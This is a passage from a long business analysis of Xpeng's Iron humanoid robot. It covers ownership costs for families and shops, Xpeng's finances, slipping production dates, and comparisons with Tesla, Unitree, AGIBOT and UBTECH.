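The Securities Times left out the second half of the comparison in its summary. Modern Robotics & A.I., which cites that summary as its source, then wrote that the robots would go to partners "rather than consumers". That is a natural guess at the missing half, but the original statement was about Xpeng's own use, not households.

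The correct reading is no better for families, because Xpeng's own operations could use the other 2%. He Xiaopeng may have left out home buyers because he was answering a different question, or he may have rounded a small number of them down to zero. A commercial partner could also rent robots to families or send robots to clean their homes, as Tau does in San Francisco.

The figure also has no dates. It describes Xpeng's current production plan, which may change by 2029, so it doesn't contradict Gu's forecast for homes. But it is strong evidence that Xpeng isn't counting on households for its first sales.

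### What a family would pay

If a family paid 300,000 yuan for an Iron and used it for five years, the robot would cost 5,000 yuan a month before any subscription, repairs or electricity. Five years is an assumption, since Xpeng doesn't appear to have published a warranty period or expected working life. If the robot lasted three years, it would cost about 8,300 yuan a month.

Repairs could add a lot to the cost. If they cost 5% of the purchase price each year and the subscription were 500 yuan a month, the total cost would average 6,750 yuan a month over five years. Selling the robot at the end for a fifth of its original price would reduce that to 5,750 yuan. Electricity would add little by comparison.

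A household could instead pay a person to do the work. Pay for domestic work varies with the city, the hours and the job, but at an illustrative 50 yuan an hour, the same 5,000 yuan a month would buy 100 hours of cleaning, or more than three hours a day. At 80 yuan an hour, it would buy about 62 hours. A family that needs someone for six hours a week would pay 1,300 yuan a month at the lower rate and 2,080 at the higher one, so Iron would be a very expensive way to get that work done.

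The robot would compare better with a full-time housekeeper, but only if it could do most of the job, which includes shopping, cooking and noticing when the baby has a temperature, as well as cleaning. If it cleaned at half a person's speed, it would need 200 hours a month to replace 100 hours of a housekeeper's cleaning, or about 244 including charging. That is about eight hours a day, which is feasible while the family is out.

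Some families can still afford Iron. Xpeng delivered more than 20,000 GX cars in the third quarter, so plenty of customers will spend this much on a machine, though they could be surer that a car would work than a household robot. 1X's NEO robot costs $20,000, less than half as much as Iron.

A cheaper Iron would widen the market. He Xiaopeng said in November 2025 that he expected the cost of robot materials to fall eventually, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%*. A family that paid 2,000 yuan a month for five years would spend 120,000 yuan on the robot. That is less than the rough estimate of 143,000 yuan for the hardware alone, so Xpeng couldn't reach that price just by accepting a lower margin.

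### What a shop would pay

A shop can spread Iron's price over many more hours of use than a family, which might use the robot for two hours a day. Iron works for 90 minutes and then charges for 20, so in a shop that is open for 12 hours a day, a robot that started fully charged would work for ten hours and charge six times.

| Buyer | Work per day | Cost per hour of work over five years | Over three years |
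|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 2 hours | 82 yuan | 137 yuan |
| Shop open every day | 10 hours | 16 yuan | 27 yuan |

This difference is a better reason to sell to shops first than anything He Xiaopeng has said about margins. A shop pays about a fifth as much for each hour of work, and the work is easier.

At ten hours a day for five years, a robot would walk and stand for more than 18,000 hours and stop to charge about 11,000 times during opening hours. Few battery packs last that long, so a shop should probably budget for at least one replacement. A shop that always wants a robot on the floor also needs a second one to work while the first charges, which doubles the cost to 10,000 yuan a month.

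Whether one robot pays for itself depends mostly on how much staff time it takes up. Suppose a sales assistant costs a shop 8,000 yuan a month for 174 hours of work, or 46 yuan an hour. If Iron did all of the assistant's work, it would save the shop 3,000 yuan a month, but that saving would disappear if other staff spent a little over two hours a day helping it. He Xiaopeng's warning about robots that need too much looking after applies even to a shop with a single Iron.

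Iron is also unlikely to do everything a shop assistant does. It can greet customers and answer questions, but a tablet on a stand could do much of that for a tiny fraction of the price. To justify the higher price, the robot has to attract people, walk them to the right product or carry things. It should attract people well at first, but less so once nearby shops have robots too.

Museums may be better customers. Iron is multilingual, so it could save more than one salary at a museum that would otherwise need several guides to cover different languages. The work may also suit a robot because the route and exhibits rarely change and visitors expect to follow a guide.

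### How many buyers there may be

He Xiaopeng thinks the worldwide market for advanced robots may be only tens of thousands of units today, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Gu wants Xpeng alone to sell tens of thousands in 2027. If He's estimate is right, Xpeng would have to win a very large share of the market to meet that target, or the market would have to grow quickly.

Xpeng argues that good robots are scarce. He Xiaopeng told investors in August that the technical barriers were very high and that Xpeng could quickly raise output to several thousand robots a month if customers wanted them. A shortage of robots that work may explain why shops and museums have bought few advanced humanoids, but so could a lack of interest. Signed orders from other companies would help show which explanation is right.

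Others at Xpeng are less certain. Jackie Gu, a vice-president, discussed the state of the industry with journalists after the November event. In *XPENG's IRON humanoid robot eyes 2027 sales at an EV-like price*, Lucia (2026) reports that Xpeng thinks humanoid makers are still looking for workable uses and business models, and that Gu named durability, reliability and a viable way to make money among the things that would matter most.

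Independent forecasts are of limited help. Morgan Stanley estimates that China will export 50,000 humanoids this year, but that figure counts manufacturers' shipments of many kinds of robots, including much cheaper ones. There seems to be no independent forecast from 2026 of how many businesses, let alone families, would pay 300,000 yuan for a humanoid.

### Whether Xpeng can afford to wait

Xpeng lost 870 million yuan in the third quarter, 129% more than a year earlier but 35% less than in the second quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter*. The company had 45.41 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, which would cover losses at the third-quarter rate for about 13 years. The third-quarter loss already includes spending on robot research.

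The change in Xpeng's cash reserves is less reassuring. They fell from 47.66 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 40.5 billion at the end of June, a drop of roughly 7.2 billion in six months. At that pace, the September total would run out in a little over three years. But car sales are usually weak in the first half, and payments to suppliers can move cash up or down regardless of profit, so the true position is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

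Reserves rose by 4.93 billion yuan in the third quarter, but money from outside investors may account for the whole increase. In August, Xpeng's robot business raised more than $900 million, about 6 billion yuan, at a valuation of over $6.3 billion including the new money. IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent and Alibaba also took part, according to *XPENG's humanoid robotics unit raises over $900 million in first funding round* (Monika, 2026). These figures imply that the investors bought about 14% of the business, and Xpeng kept control.

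The new money would pay for about two years of robot research at this year's rate, until roughly the second half of 2028. That is long enough to complete the store trial, sell robots to companies and find out whether they order more. Developing a household robot that arrives in the 2030s would require more money, from either strong commercial sales or Xpeng's car business.

黄 reports that He Xiaopeng's short- and medium-term aim is for the car business to produce a profit and positive cash flow, which would secure the investment in robots and other "physical AI". Exports should help, since they earn more than twice the gross margin of sales in China. But Xpeng's finance vice-president, James Wu, said in November that it was too early to forecast earnings for 2027, and pointed to more expensive memory chips, a new tax on batteries and smaller export rebates.

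### What investors doubt

He Xiaopeng has said that all of Xpeng's outside directors opposed the purchase of a robot company three years ago, humanoid.guide reports. The same directors now ask when the robot business could become a separate company and raise money from outside. Their change of mind shows that robots have become easier to finance, but not that customers will buy them.

Xpeng's share price doesn't clearly show how investors view Iron. The shares fell by 8.5% in New York on the day Xpeng announced the August funding, but it also published its second-quarter results that day. They rose after the third-quarter results, when Xpeng also forecast a sharp increase in car deliveries, so neither movement can be attributed to Iron. According to a company analysis on DoNews, mass production, reliability, demand and the profit model are all still unproven.

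He Xiaopeng answered such doubts by telling 孙 that Iron's sales and profits will beat the market's expectations over the next two years. Asked earlier how he could justify such an expensive machine, he gave three reasons in KrASIA's *Xpeng’s next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*: the best training data comes from people, homes and factories suit a human shape, and consumers feel an attachment to humanoids that should raise sales and bring down costs.

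The last of these reasons fits poorly with the current sales plan. A shop manager is more likely to consider the wage bill than to grow attached to the robot, and Xpeng won't learn whether families would grow attached to Iron, or pay 300,000 yuan for it, until it offers the robot to them.

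## How Xpeng's and its rivals' dates have held so far

For a year, Xpeng planned to start mass-producing Iron by the end of 2026. In November 2026 it moved the start to January 2027, a delay of a month at most. Its monthly output target has slipped further, and its date for deliveries to other companies has become less clear. Tesla has missed its own forecasts by more than Xpeng has. Meanwhile, three Chinese robot specialists have sold thousands of humanoids, mostly for shows, research and industry.

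### Iron's target dates since November 2025

When He Xiaopeng unveiled the second Iron on 5 November 2025, he announced the original plan, which was to begin large-scale production by the end of 2026, according to *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*. At the staff meeting in late May 2026 he kept that date and added that the robots would start work in Xpeng's stores in the first quarter of 2027, Gasgoo reported. In July, in September and on 12 October, Xpeng was still planning to begin by the end of 2026.

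| Date of statement | Mass production | Xpeng's own stores | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | By the end of 2026 | Among the first settings, no date | No date |
| Late May 2026 | By the end of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | No date |
| 16 July 2026 | Over 1,000 a month by the end of 2026 | No date | Deliveries from 2027 |
| 8 September 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Once mass production starts | Sales and deliveries by 2027 |
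| 12 October 2026 | By the end of 2026 | No date | Deliveries in the first half of 2027 |
| 25–27 November 2026 | January 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | Launch in the second quarter, global rollout in the second half |

He Xiaopeng was still presenting the year-end date in Paris on 12 October, TechNode reported. Five weeks later, with 45 days of 2026 left, he gave investors the date of 1 January instead. Xpeng doesn't seem to have explained why. The delay may be only a few days, since Gasgoo's June headline described a final "200-day sprint", which would end on 27 December if it began on the day of the article. The new timetable is still later than the one Xpeng gave in September, as Modern Robotics & A.I. points out.

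Xpeng has changed its wording as well as its date. In November 2025 He Xiaopeng spoke of "large-scale production", and a year later of "hardware mass production", which is a weaker commitment. Building a few dozen robots in January would meet the newer target but hardly the older one. Both phrases are translations, so the English may exaggerate the difference.

Xpeng's output target has slipped. In July the company told Ren that it expected to make more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of 2026, and it can't do that if mass production starts in January 2027. The delay will be at least a month, and probably several, because a new production line seldom reaches that rate in its first weeks.

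The date for the store trial hasn't changed since May, but Xpeng now has less time to prepare for it. Under the old plan, robots built in December could have gone into stores at any time up to the end of March. With production now due to start in January, Xpeng has to build, check and install them within the same quarter, which is feasible for a small trial.

It is harder to tell whether the date for deliveries to outside customers has changed. In September Xpeng promised deliveries only "by 2027", according to 闫, and in Paris He Xiaopeng narrowed this to the first half of 2027. Under the November plan, Gasgoo reports, Xpeng will launch Iron commercially between April and June and take it to the rest of the world from July. The Paris date holds if Chinese companies receive robots at the launch. But bdnews24.com's account of Gu's interview suggests they will have to wait until late 2027, which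 would mean the date slipped by up to six months in about six weeks. The later date seems somewhat more likely, since 孙 also reported in December that outside sales would begin in the second half of 2027.

Xpeng has roughly kept its date for Iron but changed the robot's planned jobs. In November 2025 it announced a partnership with the steelmaker Baosteel and said Irons would soon begin trial inspection work there. TechNode, reporting on the same event, expected Xpeng to start with factory automation and gradually extend Iron's use to households. In the November 2026 plan, as Gasgoo reports it, Iron will begin as a shop and tour guide and then move into training, livestreaming and hosting. Gasgoo's account mentions neither Baosteel nor factory work.

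### He Xiaopeng takes over the robot unit

On 10 June 2026 He Xiaopeng took direct command of the robot business to push it towards mass production, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026). *From cars to humanoids* (Chen, 2026) reports that he had already been spending at least one full day a week on it for a year. In a memo to staff, he compared the unit's position with that of Xpeng's car business eight years earlier, just before it launched its first car, the G3. He also described a reorganisation that put AI, rather than conventional software engineering, at the centre of the robot's reasoning and movement.

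He Xiaopeng may have taken over the project because it had become more important or because it was in trouble. The memo supports the first explanation, though companies tend to present such changes positively to staff. The reorganisation came about six months before a production deadline, which suggests that he was also dissatisfied with some of the earlier work. He kept the year-end target at the time, and the later delay was short, so the takeover may have helped.

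It is unconfirmed whether a project leader left around the same time. LC Mi headed the robotics centre at the time of the May meeting, and Gasgoo's account of the takeover mentions no change in that post.

### Xpeng's robotaxis and Iron's factory job

At its November 2025 event, Xpeng also said it planned to launch three robotaxi models of its own in 2026 and start pilot services in cities including Guangzhou, TechNode reported. In October 2026 Gu talked to CNA about robotaxi trials abroad in 2027, which suggests that the programme is continuing. But it is unclear whether Xpeng launched all three models in 2026 or when any pilot in Guangzhou began, so the robotaxi plan doesn't yet show how well Xpeng keeps its dates.

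Xpeng advertised Iron in November 2024 as already working on a car assembly line. A year later, He Xiaopeng said the trial had failed because of wear and cost, though TechNode reported that same week that Iron was still training at the Guangzhou factory, where it sorted and transported parts. Xpeng had put the robot in the factory when it said it had, but had overestimated its value there. The store trial could go the same way if Irons arrive in showrooms on time but cause more trouble than they save.

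### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla started building its humanoid, Optimus, about three months before Xpeng's planned date. On 21 October 2026 it announced early production in Fremont, California, where it used to make the Model S and Model X. Tesla has installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer", because parts of the design are still changing.

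Electrek reports that Musk once predicted Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots in 2026. To reach that number after the October announcement, Tesla would have had to make about 140 a day for the rest of the year. Tesla has almost certainly missed the forecast by a wide margin, but outsiders can't tell by how much. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, points out that Tesla's third-quarter report gives no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and leaves its production capacity blank.

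Tesla's outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027 for Optimus. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk listed the hands, the AI and durability as the work still to do. Tesla wants to be sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use, a worry similar to the one that ended Xpeng's screw-tightening trial. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk warned that the slowest supplier will limit how many robots Tesla can make.

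Like Xpeng, Tesla puts businesses before homes. Its first buyers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, a setting that Xpeng tried and left.

In early December Musk again said large-scale production of Optimus would come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, notes that Musk gave the same date in October and did not say how many robots Tesla would build. News reports also word his timeline for homes differently, so there is no firm date for homes to hold Tesla to.

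Musk warned in October not to expect large sales in 2027, but Tesla can still produce Optimus on a large scale late that year because it plans to keep many of the robots. Tesla's cars form a large fleet that collects data, and Optimus has no equivalent, so Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Building that many would make Tesla one of the world's largest producers of humanoids before it had any outside customers.

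If Xpeng and Tesla keep to their current plans, Xpeng will begin production later but deliver to customers at about the same time or up to several months earlier. Lambert judges that Xpeng and Boston Dynamics, the robot maker owned by Hyundai, are at least as far along as Tesla. Xiaomi has a humanoid working in its own car factory. Neither Hyundai nor Xiaomi seems to have published a count of humanoids sold to others, so the carmakers as a group have so far announced more production plans than sales.

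### Unitree and AGIBOT

The Chinese specialists don't have this problem. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, according to its listing prospectus, as cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Its revenue, which includes products other than humanoids, rose 70% to 665 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026.

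Most of Unitree's robots go to commercial shows and research. 杜 (2026), in *宇树发布上市后首份财报*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, adds that they have not yet been used widely in production work or proved their real value there. Unlike a household, a performer or a laboratory can use a robot that only dances well, because the audience comes for the dancing and the researchers want to write the rest of the software themselves.

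Unitree can already make and sell robot bodies at a profit, and it is now paying to make them able to understand and finish tasks. Its third-quarter net profit fell by 17% although revenue rose, because it spent much more on research and sales and its profit margin on each robot shrank. Research took about 19% of revenue, and the added spending went mainly into AI models, computing power, staff and new products, according to ifeng's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Xpeng will face the same expense after it has solved production. Unitree has given no date for a household product, only Wang Xingxing's forecast of a breakthrough between 2028 and 2036.

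AGIBOT is also among the largest makers of humanoids. It announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th in March 2026, and had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is roughly 1,700 a month, with little sign of acceleration. Xpeng's opening goal of 1,000 a month is about 60% of that pace, which is ambitious for a company that has not yet delivered any robots to outside customers.

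The 20,000 may not all be humanoids. Global Times describes them that way, but AGIBOT (2026) calls the machine it completed in March simply its 10,000th "robot". The same release also advertises a four-legged robot and a single-armed one for light work alongside people.

AGIBOT sells robots for entertainment, shops, warehouses, factories and security patrols. It markets its A3 humanoid for performances in which 100 robots move in step. Its April release gives only a vague figure for robots at work, "hundreds" across multiple projects, although the company had built its 10,000th robot a month earlier. That figure may cover only complete packages for particular industries, and customers who bought a robot alone may be using thousands more. But if several thousand were doing regular work, AGIBOT would have had good reason to advertise it. The release lists domestic tasks as a use for the company's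 most advanced hand but gives no date for robots in homes.

### UBTECH's sales and its home robot

UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, for about 820 million yuan including services. It sold another 921 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 1,946.7% on the year before according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

Despite that percentage increase, UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids fell by roughly 11% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. An increase of 1,946.7% to 921 means that it sold about 45 in the first half of 2025, so it must have sold about 1,034 in the second half. The fall may be seasonal, as many business customers take deliveries before the end of the year. It is still a warning for Xpeng, because UBTECH said at the end of 2025 that it could build more than 6,000 a year, and it is now selling at less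 than a third of that rate.

UBTECH's revenue per full-size humanoid averaged about 640,000 yuan in the first half of 2026, more than twice Iron's minimum price, although the figure includes custom work for the buyer. Almost all of the revenue came from industries other than education. UBTECH's orders in 2025 came from carmakers and other manufacturers, logistics companies, and centres that collect training data for robots. 廖 describes the factory work as trials.

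UBTECH also has a humanoid for homes, the U1, and set an early delivery date for it. The robot has a lifelike face and is meant for emotional companionship, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Ultra-bionic Humanoid Robot Pre-orders Surpass 2,110 Units* (2026). Advance sales began on 2 June 2026 on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. UBTECH planned to deliver in 2026, and orders had passed 10,000 by the end of June, according to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026). Orders later reached 13,361. Prices range from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan.

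These orders are the best evidence so far that Chinese households might pay for a full-size humanoid. ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026) treats them as a sudden surge in a market people had thought was years away. But the buyers ordered a companion rather than a robot to do chores, and an order is weaker evidence than a robot that the customer has paid for and kept. There seems to be no public count of U1s in homes as of early December, and UBTECH has until the end of the month to meet its date.

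Some U1s will go to a business first. On 11 November UBTECH agreed to supply Yongda, a large Chinese car dealer, with 400 of the 169,800-yuan U1 Pros by the end of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that Yongda will use them for demonstrations, promotion and customer service, and that the two companies plan to sell and lease robots.

The Yongda order matters more to Xpeng than UBTECH's household orders do. If UBTECH delivers on time, its humanoids will be at a car dealer before Iron starts the same kind of job, and they will cost a little over half of Iron's minimum price. Iron has a more capable body, judging by its specifications, and may be much better at guiding visitors around. But a dealer who mainly wants a robot to greet customers may not pay an extra 130,000 yuan for fingers that the job hardly uses.

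### The makers side by side

The table gives the latest known position of each maker. "Not stated" means that the published accounts give no clear figure or date.

| Maker and robot | Production start | Units delivered | First customers or uses | Stated date for homes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpeng, Iron | January 2027, planned | None reported outside the company | Xpeng's own stores | Around 2029 or later for wide use; Gu's first homes one to two years after commercial success | Over 300,000 yuan |
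| Tesla, Optimus | October 2026, early production | None to outside customers | Tesla's own training, then industrial companies around the end of 2027 | Reports differ | Not stated |
| Unitree, humanoids | In production by 2025 | 5,511 in 2025 | Shows and research | None | Not stated |
| AGIBOT, humanoids | In production by 2025 | 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | Entertainment, shops, industry | None | Not stated |
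| UBTECH, full-size humanoids | In production by 2025 | 1,079 in 2025; 921 in the first half of 2026 | Industry, data centres for robot training, education | None, apart from the U1 | About 640,000 yuan on average, with services |
| UBTECH, U1 | Deliveries due in 2026 | No public count; 13,361 ordered | Households, plus 400 for a car dealer | 2026, for companionship | From 119,800 yuan |
| 1X, NEO | April 2026, full-scale | None confirmed in customers' homes | 1X's employees | 2026 | $20,000, or $499 a month |
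| Figure, humanoids | Not stated | No home deliveries reported | Its own tests in 30 rented homes | Not stated | Not stated |

The companies that have delivered the most robots have set no date for housework. The two that set 2026 dates for putting robots in homes have yet to show that they met those dates, and one of them is selling its robot as a companion. None of the makers in the table has documented a completed sale of a humanoid that does household chores without remote help.

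### Why shipment counts mislead

Published counts of global humanoid shipments differ by nearly a factor of two, so they don't show how far ahead the specialists are. An industry body said China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total, which implies at least 41,000 worldwide. AGIBOT, citing Counterpoint Research, says its 9,700 shipments made up 43.1% of the world market in the same period, which implies about 22,500 worldwide.

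Different definitions of a humanoid could explain most of the gap. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, of which 921 were full-size. The other 15,202 were presumably smaller machines, many of them for schools and consumers. Adding them to Counterpoint's implied total gives about 37,700, close to the industry body's figure. This explanation is a guess, since 廖 notes that the industry body did not disclose its method, but counting small robots can greatly inflate a total that readers may take to mean machines like Iron.

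Companies can also count a robot at different stages, such as when it is built or when it is booked as a sale. Unitree built 501 more humanoids in 2025 than it booked as sales. Some were probably still in stock, and others had reached customers who had not yet formally accepted them. A company can look busier by quoting the number built, so investors would do better to look at the number that customers have accepted and paid for.

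Even a completed sale reveals little about what the robot does afterwards:

- A laboratory buys a robot to study it. The robot may spend most of the year on a stand while researchers rewrite its software, so the sale is evidence that the hardware is good enough for research.
- A show needs a robot that repeats a routine well, and the organisers can rehearse it on a stage they control.
- A rental firm may hire out one robot to dozens of customers, so sales can undercount how many people try a humanoid. They can also overstate demand if the firm buys a stock that then sits in a warehouse.
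- A maker that puts robots in its own buildings has nobody outside to refuse them. Tesla's Academy and Xpeng's store trial both belong here.

Hours of work would be a better measure than shipments, which count each robot equally however much it works. A rental robot that performs for four hours on 60 days a year works 240 hours. An Iron that works ten hours a day in a shop would reach that in 24 days.

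The counts arguably deserve more weight. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that growth now depends less on demonstration orders and government-backed pilots, and that regular use is spreading in industry, tourism, research and education. A company that makes robots in large numbers also shows that it can keep their quality steady and repair them, which Xpeng has yet to prove. But even 20,000 robots in shows and factories would be little evidence of whether a robot can do housework such as loading a dishwasher.

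Xpeng's first figures will need the same care. If it reports 1,000 Irons built by the end of March, many could be in its own stores and factories or in storage. A smaller number delivered to unrelated companies, some of which had ordered more, would be much more convincing. Gasgoo expects the robots' efficiency, stability and running costs in the store trial to decide whether commercial clients place orders.

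### Whether Xpeng is early, late or typical

Xpeng's production start is nearly on time by its own plan. He Xiaopeng gave the original date almost 14 months ahead, and a slip of up to 31 days adds at most about 7% to the wait. Electrek wrote in September that every humanoid timeline had slipped, including Xpeng's. That is hard to check for Unitree and AGIBOT, whose early targets are less well documented than their output. Among the carmakers, Xpeng's slip is small compared with Tesla's.

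Xpeng is behind its rivals. AGIBOT had made 5,000 humanoids more than a year before Iron's planned start, and UBTECH and Unitree were also selling theirs in 2025. Xpeng will also miss its July target of making 1,000 a month by the end of 2026. All of this assumes that production begins in January, and Xpeng has not yet announced that it has.

None of Xpeng's dates for home use has passed yet, so it has neither met nor missed them. He Xiaopeng forecasts wide use in homes from around 2029 or 2030, which is typical of an industry in which most makers expect to serve businesses first. 1X and UBTECH set earlier dates, but 1X promised a robot with remote human help and UBTECH promised a companion, rather than a robot that could do housework on its own.

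Gu's forecast of one to two years fits the same pattern if it runs from commercial success. If it runs from the interview, Xpeng would have to put Iron in homes 10 to 22 months after starting production, after first serving businesses. Even 1X, which started with homes, has no confirmed customer delivery yet. Xpeng could still place a few Irons in homes by late 2028, especially with remote operators, but a robot that did the chores by itself by then would be early by the standards of every maker in the table.
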